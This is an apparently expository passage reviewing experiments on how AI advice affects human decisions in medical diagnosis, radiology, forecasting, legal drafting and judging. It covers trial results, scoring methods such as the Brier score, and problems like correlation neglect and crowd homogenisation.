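The scoring may also explain some of the gap between 76% and 92%. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the same 19-point marking scheme, which gives 12 points for listing findings for and against the three diagnoses and only two for the final diagnosis. A chatbot can fill in such lists in seconds, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out findings she takes for granted. The chatbot could therefore raise scores by making written answers more complete. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with the chatbot had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, though the interval, from 0.9 to 4.0, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

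The chatbot's score is also uncertain. It comes from 18 answers, three to each of the six cases, and the confidence interval for its lead over the unassisted doctors runs from 2 to 30 points. The trial is good evidence that access to GPT-4 did not greatly change these doctors' performance, but much weaker evidence about how far they scored below the chatbot.

GPT-4 did help doctors with a different task, deciding how to manage patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a later trial of this task with 92 doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 may be more useful for planning care than for diagnosis, or the extra time may explain part of the higher scores.

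### What radiologists did with a probability

Transcripts of chatbot sessions do not show how much weight a doctor gave each suggestion. Researchers can study this more closely in radiology because both the AI and the radiologist can give their assessments as probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible condition.

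The researchers separately varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). They did this because a common argument for keeping doctors involved is that they have information the AI lacks. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

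Five experienced chest radiologists set the reference standard. Seeing the patient's history brought participants' probabilities 4% closer to that standard. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought participants' probabilities 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the standard, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of participants.

Gains on some cases and losses on others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Extra information cannot make an ideal user's decisions worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the AI's predictions with their own information incorrectly.

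To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists who had read the same cases with and without AI. They modelled each revised opinion as

log odds with AI = *d* × log odds without AI + *b* × log strength of the AI's evidence.

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI would be to give that probability if the patient had the condition than if not. An ideal user has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to her own. Radiologists could depart from this ideal by giving the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion (*b* smaller than *d*), which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. They could also treat their own reading and the AI's reading of the same X-ray as independent evidence, a form of correlation neglect, as in the model of Amin and colleagues.

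The researchers separated the two mistakes by calculating the AI's evidence in several ways. One version used the AI's probability alone. The others used a statistical model that predicted the reference standard from both the AI's probability and the radiologist's unassisted opinion, to calculate what the AI added to that opinion. The first version, which ignored the overlap between the two, fitted the radiologists' revised opinions much better, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists were making both mistakes.

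Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, and that a radiologist puts a particular patient's chance at 20% while the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's figure is well above the 10% average, so if she ignores the overlap she will raise her estimate, to about 32% with the fitted weights. But her 20% already takes account of the shadow that raised the AI's estimate. If the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays that look like this to her, its 40% is mildly reassuring, and she should have gone below 20%.

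Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI increased their average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would point them in the right direction without exaggerating the evidence, and the AI reduced their average error by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, it would point them in the right direction but exaggerate the evidence, and the AI increased their average error by 0.032. Across all readings, these changes nearly cancel out.

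As the theory suggests, low trust in the AI partly protects these radiologists from double counting, so a course that only persuaded them to trust it more could do harm. In the example, the radiologist's estimate would be 60% instead of 32% if they gave the AI's evidence full weight.

The average result seems solid because it held under several other ways of setting the reference standard and analysing the readings. The explanation depends on more assumptions, including that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything she and the AI both saw in the image. The researchers also had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. CheXpert gave only probabilities and did not mark the suspicious area. Marking it might have helped radiologists recognise what they had already counted.

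### Who benefits

In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. This is weak evidence that AI helps some radiologists more than others, because about half would do better by chance even if the AI had no effect on anyone. Being able to predict who gains would be better evidence. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted this in later analyses of radiologists. But in a 2026 paper, Daniel Martin found larger gains among people with a more realistic view of their own accuracy. This makes sense, since knowing when to override an AI depends partly on knowing when one is likely to be right.

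These experiments can wrongly suggest that AI helps weak readers the most. If a radiologist misreads several X-rays without AI because of bad luck, she will look like a weak reader, but she will probably do better when she reads the same X-rays again, whether or not the AI helps. To avoid this error, researchers have to measure skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another.

The negative finding matters most to a hospital, which cannot assume that it should give the software to junior radiologists and may have to test how each person performs with it. The LLM trials offer little further guidance. Goh and colleagues saw similar results for senior doctors and doctors in training, and Bentegeac and colleagues found no clear differences by specialty or experience, but both trials were too small to rule out such differences.

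### An AI that comments on the doctor's reasoning

Everett and colleagues tested whether a better way of working with the AI could close the gap Goh and colleagues found. They used the same six cases and marking scheme, and a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case. The AI could then summarise where they agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis, and the doctor could discuss this with it before answering.

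The researchers assigned 70 doctors to two groups. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering and scored 85% on average. The other group answered first and scored 75%, then saw the AI's analysis and scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted doctors' scores. The trial therefore shows augmentation, at least on this marking scheme, but not complementarity.

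Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the tailored system, because unassisted doctors and GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in the earlier trial. That is plausible, but no group in the new trial used the ordinary chatbot. The doctors in the new trial were also more familiar with AI (39% used it weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial). They watched a live demonstration and had to enter every case into the system. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gains.

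The order of work affected the AI as well as the doctors. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. When the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had told the model to disregard the doctor's answer when forming its own, but it did not always do so. In the theory's terms, showing the AI the doctor's answer increases the overlap between them, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

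The AI also seemed more useful for decisions about patients when doctors saw it first. These doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. In the group that saw it second, the advice raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

### Later trials

Other trials have tested newer models, specialised products and less experienced users. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, in which 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatology cases. Half of the doctors used Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators had cleared for medical use. Bentegeac and colleagues used GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held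 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant listened and made suggestions. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial of ChatGPT-4o with 68 students, and a preprint by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) reports how long the students took.

| Trial | What people without AI could consult | What counted as right | Without AI | With AI | Time with AI |
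|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLIANCE | Their usual resources | First diagnosis | 35.0% | 33.3% | 54% shorter |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Nothing | Any of three diagnoses | 37.2% | 57.5% | No clear difference |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Nothing | Any of three diagnoses | 62.3% | 74.6% | 10.7% longer |
| Roemer and colleagues | Traditional resources | First diagnosis | 32.4% | 77.5% | 76% longer |

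Both positive trials with qualified doctors in the table compared AI advice with no help. That shows whether the advice is useful, but a hospital usually wants to know whether it is better than the search engines and reference works its doctors already have. Everett and colleagues did find a gain over conventional resources, as did the trial with students. The students had more to learn from the model than a specialist would, but they also did better than the model alone, which is rare in these trials.

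In ALLIANCE, an AI called Prof. Valmed made doctors faster but no more accurate. They took an average of 94 seconds per case with it and 206 seconds without it. Prof. Valmed's own first diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time, about as often as the doctors', so following it more closely would not have helped much. Doctors using it included the right diagnosis among their three 49.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

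Saving half the time at the same accuracy would be valuable in a busy clinic. But after the doctors saw the advice, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Overconfidence might lead a doctor to skip a test that would have revealed a mistake.

In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time, so its advice could help the doctors much more. The doctors first answered wrongly in 178 cases where the AI was right, and they corrected 85 of these answers. In the rest, just over half, they rejected or overlooked the right answer on the screen. This fits the idea that doctors in the earlier GPT-4 trial missed good suggestions. Poor prompting cannot explain the kidney trial result, because the researchers prepared the suggestions and every doctor saw them.

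Wrong advice did much less damage, leading doctors to change only one of the 69 answers that were right at first. Those 69 seem to include cases where the AI was also right, so doctors may have accepted wrong advice at a higher rate than one in 69. Under-reliance was still clearly the larger problem. By contrast, ALLIANCE reports substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. Making doctors more willing to follow AI would probably have helped in the first trial and might have done harm in the second.

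Cusacovich and colleagues found a good way to check whether a mistake shared by a doctor and an AI assistant comes from the AI. The assistant generated suggestions in every consultation, but doctors could see them in only half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Most of the shared mistakes would therefore probably have happened without doctors seeing the suggestion. The difference could be due to chance, and trials that insert wrong advice on purpose can measure it more precisely. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

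Training in using AI may also matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues of doctors in a lower-middle-income country who had taken a course in using AI. The doctors scored 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one, a far larger gain than in the first GPT-4 trial. But because the trial compared doctors with and without the LLM, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the course.

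### What test cases leave out

When a vignette begins, a clinician has already done part of the diagnosis by interviewing the patient, choosing which findings to record and leaving out most of the irrelevant ones. This probably makes an LLM look better than it would in practice, because it learned from many texts of this kind and does not have to notice that a patient is avoiding a question. Simulated consultations are closer to practice, because the doctor has to ask for the information and the assistant can use only what the doctor learns. But an LLM played the patients, and real patients are likely to be less orderly.

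Researchers also tend to choose difficult cases. Goh and colleagues avoided simple ones, and Cusacovich and colleagues selected cases that doctors might miss. When doctors get more than half the cases wrong, the AI has many mistakes to correct. In a clinic where most diagnoses are straightforward, the same tool would have fewer chances to help, and its unnecessary warnings would matter more.

The experiments also differ from ordinary practice in how much time doctors have. The radiologists had no time limit and took 2.8 minutes per patient, and the doctors in the first GPT-4 trial took about nine minutes per case. In several of the trials that found gains, people using AI also took longer. A family doctor with a full waiting room might not have those extra minutes, and could skip the advice or accept it without checking.

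Doctors may be less careful with test cases, since a wrong answer harms nobody. In the radiology experiment, though, participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of AI. But neither comparison reproduces the fear of a lawsuit or of missing a cancer, which might change how a doctor responds when the AI's assessment differs from hers. Test cases also cannot show whether patients end up healthier.

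Most of these trials also made sure doctors saw the advice. Everett and colleagues required everyone to paste each case into the system, and in the kidney trial the suggestion appeared automatically. Goh and colleagues let doctors choose whether to use the chatbot, but all 22 whose transcripts survived tried it, as might be expected of volunteers for a study of AI. In ordinary work, a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may never ask the AI for advice.

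## Forecasting experiments, where events settle who was right

Medical test cases need a panel of experts or a biopsy to establish the right answer, and published cases may be in the AI's training data. Questions about the future avoid both problems. If researchers ask in November how many migrants will reach Europe by sea in December, the answer doesn't exist yet, so it can't be in the training data, and anyone can look it up in January.

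Some researchers save time by testing an AI on past events and hiding later news from it, but it is hard to hide all of it. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) estimated in *AIA Forecaster* that about 1.65% of their system's search results revealed something about later events, although this barely changed the system's score.

### The Brier score

A single event cannot show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Researchers therefore score many forecasts, usually with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

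Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

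A forecast of 90% scores 0.08 better than a forecast of 70% if the event happens and 0.32 worse if it does not. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 90% is on average no better than forecasting 50%. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore state the probability she believes.

When there are few questions, an overconfident forecaster can outscore an accurate one by luck. If six unrelated events each have a 70% chance, someone who always says 90% has a 42% chance of outscoring someone who always says 70%. With 30 events, that chance falls to 8%. A forecasting experiment therefore needs many questions as well as many people.

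### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 991 members of the public. In November 2023, participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation and the price of a dollar in roubles. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot to consult.

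Two of the chatbots ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model. The good assistant had instructions based on the habits of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The poor assistant had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. When the researchers asked both for their own forecasts, the poor one was further from the truth on all six questions. For example, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471%, compared with 20% for the good one.

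The control group used an older and much weaker model that was instructed not to forecast. The experiment therefore compares strong assistants with a weak one. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that people would have done better with no chatbot, though they think this unlikely.

Because the answers were quantities, the researchers measured how far each person's answer was from the true value instead of using the Brier score. They limited the influence of extreme answers and put the questions on a common scale, where lower scores are better.

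| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 |

On all six questions, the good assistant reduced error by 24% and the poor one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. But this result depends on one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network. Many participants gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. People with the poor assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the poor one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Leaving it out seems reasonable, but the researchers decided to do so only after seeing the data.

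The poor assistant helped either way, so the benefit cannot come only from accurate advice. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. A biased forecast may also help someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude. The poor assistant's forecast of the number of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had the smallest errors on that question, perhaps because many people in the other groups were wrong by much more. The control chatbot gave no numbers, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gain.

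For buyers, the result means that even a tool that gives bad advice can pass an augmentation test if its users know little about the subject. Prior skill made no clear difference to the benefit in this experiment, but the researchers measured skill with only a few short questions and did not include a group of experts.

### Different ways of using the same models

An average can also hide large differences between users. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study with 77 students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts. Each team answered ten of 30 questions from Polymarket, a *prediction market* where people bet real money on events. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro.

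Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100.

| Source of the forecast | People | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| With AI, mostly adopting its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| With AI, using it to confirm a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| With AI, reasoning back and forth | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
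| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The nine people who reasoned with the AI did better than any of the four models alone. The nine who used it to confirm a guess scored worse than the 25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The average for all 42 people with AI works out to about 13.6, slightly better than humans alone and much worse than the AI alone.

Ming's summary describes the largest group as matching the model, but its score of 10.4 was worse than even the weakest model's 7.1. These people would have done better by copying the AI's forecasts.

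The successful nine scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view. Among people with AI, intelligence test scores did not predict accuracy. But nobody assigned people to these ways of working, so the nine might have forecast well however they used the AI. Teammates also discussed the same questions, so their scores are not independent.

Some of the data look odd. The scores of people without AI varied very little, although different teams answered different sets of ten questions. Ming also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, but a Brier score is an average of squares and can't be negative. Ming presents the study as preliminary and plans a larger one with the analysis registered in advance. Until then, this study gives stronger evidence that users differ than it does about which kind of user succeeds.

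### Advising people or averaging with them

An organisation with a human forecast and an AI forecast does not have to show either to the other forecaster. It can simply average the two. Suppose the human says 90% and the AI says 50%, so the average is 70%. If the event happens, the average scores 0.09, while the two separate scores have a mean of 0.13. If it does not happen, the figures are 0.49 and 0.53. The average is better by 0.04 either way, which is the square of half the gap between the forecasts. Over many questions,

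score of the averaged forecast = mean of the two scores − *D*/4,

where *D* is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. It follows that averaging beats the better forecaster only if their scores differ by less than *D*/2. It works well for two forecasters of similar skill who often disagree, and badly when one is much better than the other.

*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared averaging with advice, although the humans advised the AI. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17–28% more accurate after receiving the median human forecast, but simply averaging the human and AI forecasts was even more accurate. The models apparently gave the human forecasts the wrong weight, as radiologists did with the AI's probabilities.

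Alur and colleagues combined their AI's forecasts with market prices, which reflect the opinions of many traders. On difficult questions from busy markets, the market scored 0.111 and the AI 0.126 (lower is better). A weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.106, so the AI added information even though it was the weaker forecaster. On an easier set of questions, the AI did much better than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097, and the combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone.

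Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found a similar loss when they asked people and AI models which of 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final result, the best human's had 0.45, and the two combined had 0.67. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to a much better AI makes the result worse. With only 30 projects, the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 might be due to chance. The humans also never discussed the projects with the AI.

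Yes-or-no answers cannot be averaged in the same way, but a second person can settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that accepts an answer if one human and the AI independently agree on it, and otherwise lets another human decide. If humans are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the rule is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three such humans.

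Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets, two of them on forecasting. It beat the majority vote in all six and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but it never beat the AI alone. The AI was more accurate than the humans in every dataset, and its errors overlapped with theirs.

The best method may also depend on the subject. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets to forecast whether published findings would replicate. Human-only markets did best in some fields, and markets that included AI traders in others.

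None of these studies compared the forecasts people made with AI advice to a simple average of the AI's forecasts and those the same people would have made alone. That comparison would show whether the conversation with the AI adds anything beyond averaging.

### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

The value of human involvement depends on how well AI forecasts alone, which has changed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasting. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

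The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment supplies clients with superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. It objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. It also suspects that some AI systems mostly repeat market prices. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

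A contest run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids some of these problems. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which were hidden from the AI systems. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts and scored the resulting probabilities against what happened. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, meaning they gave the true outcome a probability about 1% higher in relative terms. This lead could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points, or about 22%.

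Individual professionals still did better than individual AI systems, taking nine of the top ten places when Metaculus ranked everyone together, and the AI systems caught up only when taken as a group.

AI alone now forecasts better than the general public, so trials of AI advice for the public need to compare assisted people with AI alone. On 498 questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108, superforecasters 0.111 and a survey of the public 0.145, where lower is better. A trial showing that AI helps ordinary people forecast therefore leaves open whether those people add anything to the AI, and the choice of comparison matters just as much in other fields.

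Parity with the AI makes combining forecasts more promising for experts. If two forecasters have equal scores, *D*/2 is larger than the difference between their scores whenever they disagree at all, so their average must beat both. But there seems to be no published experiment from 2026 that gives expert forecasters a current model and compares them with both similar experts working alone and the AI alone. Good Judgment says it always keeps humans involved in its client work, where it has not found LLMs to be as good as its superforecasters. It describes this as a small sample and gives no scores.

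### Few questions and related questions

More participants cannot make up for a small set of questions. The study by Schoenegger and colleagues had almost a thousand participants, but one question out of six changed which assistant performed better. Even with 99 questions, the Metaculus result is compatible with anything from a lead of about 5 points for the professionals to one of about 2 points for the AI team.

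Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. A financial shock can move share prices, exchange rates and cryptocurrencies together, so a forecaster who happens to expect it can look skilled on questions about all three. Alur and colleagues' difficult set has 1,610 questions, which come from asking about each of 322 markets on five different dates. Metaculus gives less weight to some related questions when it ranks AI systems, and researchers can also treat each group of related questions as a single unit when they calculate uncertainty.

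### What happens to the crowd

The median of many people's forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI, their errors may be in the same direction and stop cancelling.

In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, leaving out the Bitcoin question, the poor assistant reduced the average person's error from 0.67 to 0.47 but increased the error of the group's median forecast from 0.15 to 0.28. A likely reason is that the control group's errors were large but scattered, while the poor assistant pushed its users in the same direction. The good assistant reduced the median's error from 0.15 to 0.11. The experiment shows that advice can help individuals while making their combined forecast worse, but it does not settle whether AI advice harms crowds, because the poor assistant's group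 had the best median when the Bitcoin question was included.

Consulting several AI models may not restore the lost variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate, have no shared tendency to guess too high or too low, and have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them leaves a fraction

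*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*

of the squared error. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 would keep 85% of it, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would keep only 47%.

Spiro also looked for signs that human crowds had begun to copy AI. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts did not move detectably towards the models' answers, after adjusting for both moving towards the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with those from about two months after, when few people would have been using an LLM to forecast.

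Variety also matters when AI systems advise one another. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models became more accurate after reviewing each other's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not. A forecasting team can protect the variety of its members' forecasts by recording them before anyone sees the AI's. The team can also use this record to check later whether the advice helped.

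## Experiments in legal work and hiring, where the right answer is disputed

Judges, lawyers and recruiters often have no right answer to check their decisions against, whereas forecasters eventually learn whether an event happened. Two experienced judges can give different sentences for the same crime without either making a clear mistake, and an employer rarely finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. To test whether AI advice improves such decisions, researchers need a substitute for the right answer.

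### Substitutes for a right answer

Legal studies mostly use graders who don't know which work involved AI. Graders can assess reasoning and clarity, but they often disagree. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), two experienced Pakistani lawyers compared pairs of court opinions and preferred the same one 73% of the time. If one opinion in each pair really is better, and the lawyers make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each picks the better one about 84% of the time. Such mistakes make a real effect look smaller. If AI improved 60% of opinions and made the rest worse, these graders would prefer the AI version only 57% of the time.

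Researchers can also compare a decision with what other judges decided. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the average sentence given by a group of judges as its benchmark. All the LLMs came closer to that average than the judges did, and the paper suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges. That doesn't follow, because the average may not be the right sentence. Suppose three judges give two, four and six years, and a model gives four and a half. The model is only half a year from the average, but if the right sentence is two years, the model is off by two and a half years and the judges are off by only two on average.

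Measuring consistency also can't show what a judge should take into account. *Judge AI* (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The opposite was true of the judges. The model's decisions will appeal to people who think judges should apply the rules strictly, but perhaps not to those who think mercy is part of the job.

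In hiring experiments, researchers can use test cases with a known right answer, for example by writing job applications for people whose maths scores they already know. The question is then narrower than the employer's, because a good engineer needs more than maths.

Later events, such as whether a new employee stays or a losing party appeals, are closer to what organisations care about. But these events also depend on things other than the quality of the original decision. Some people leave jobs to go back to university, and some litigants cannot afford an appeal. Employers also see whether someone stays only if they hired that person, which is an example of the selective labels problem.

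### Legal writing

The early trials with law students used GPT-4. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared students' scores on law school exams with and without the model. GPT-4 significantly improved scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. With its help, students at the bottom of the class did much better, while those at the top did worse.

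In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) moved from exams to realistic legal work. They trained 60 students to use GPT-4 and asked each to draft a complaint, a contract, a client memo and part of an employee handbook, with or without the model. Blind graders found only slight and inconsistent gains in quality, mostly among the weakest students, but the gains in speed were large and consistent, up to 32% according to Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Legal Work Impact Likely on Speed, Not Quality, Study Says* (2023).

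*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a trial of two newer tools, o1-preview and Vincent. The first is an OpenAI model that plans its answer before giving it, and the second is a legal product that retrieves real legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. Both tools significantly raised the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 38–115% with Vincent and 34–140% with o1-preview.

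LLMs sometimes make up cases that sound real, which particularly worries lawyers. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. Students using Vincent produced about as much invented material as students without AI. This result is useful because anyone can look up whether a case exists, so it depends less on a grader's taste than a mark for clarity does.

A later trial with about 100 law students tested whether using AI to complete work weakens understanding. According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and students who had used it in the early stages afterwards understood the legal principles as well as those who had not.

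These trials measure written work much more than decisions, since a memo with high marks can still reach the wrong conclusion. The multiple-choice questions in the first study come closest to a decision with a known answer, and GPT-4 helped students with those. The trials also compare students who had AI with students who didn't. One of the researchers argues in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That is the augmentation test, which doesn't show whether the students improved on what the tools would have written alone.

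### Judges with an AI assistant

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan, where Mehmood and colleagues built a chatbot called JudgeGPT. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and cites the passages it finds. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups: 1,197 received the chatbot and a course on using it in court work, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course.

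The targeted course led judges to use AI much more than the general course did. Over roughly 40 weeks, judges with the targeted course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 for those with the general course. The targeted course also led judges to ask more often for help improving or summarising text, and less often for answers to open legal questions, which take more work to verify.

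Districts where a larger share of judges were trained resolved more cases. In a typical district, where about 20% of judges had the chatbot and the targeted course, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. This evidence is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests, because court records give totals only by district and the researchers could not compare individual judges. They compared districts by their share of trained judges, which seems to depend partly on how many judges enrolled, and the researchers did not randomise enrolment.

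The size of the effect also raises doubts. If 20% of the judges produced the whole 6.3% increase, each of them must have resolved nearly a third more cases. But a typical judge decides 115 cases a month, so 212 prompts in nine months is about one for every five cases. Such light use seems unlikely to have so large an effect. Perhaps the course helped in other ways, or the districts that enrolled more judges were improving anyway.

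Resolving cases faster would be a poor result if the rulings got worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, by less than 1%, but it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these rulings. Mehmood and colleagues also had an LLM compare each judge's opinions from before and after the rollout, without telling it which was which. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the targeted course and 42% for judges without the chatbot. The LLM's ratings matched the two lawyers' pooled view about 71% of the time, nearly as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. But opinions from judges with the chatbot also contained more AI-written text, and an LLM may rate text like its own more highly.

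The experiment therefore shows much more about how judges work with a research and drafting assistant than about whether they reach better rulings. Experiments that show judges a recommended ruling and score the result against an independent standard seem to be rare, partly because there is no right answer to score against. The randomised trial of bail risk scores in Wisconsin had the same problem in a real court.

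Other researchers measure whether the public accepts such advice. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered a machine's decisions less fair than a human judge's, but the gap shrank when a human reviewed the machine's recommendation and made the final decision. Acceptance matters to courts, but people would presumably give the same rating to a judge who approved every recommendation without reading the file.

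### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An older hiring experiment is the source of a popular claim that better AI can make people careless. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a model of a worker who can either check a case herself, which takes effort, or follow the AI. Suppose checking always reveals the right answer, but she checks only if it raises her chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. If the AI leaves her 80% sure, she checks and gets the case right. If a better AI leaves her 92% sure, she follows it without checking, and her accuracy falls from 100% to 92%.

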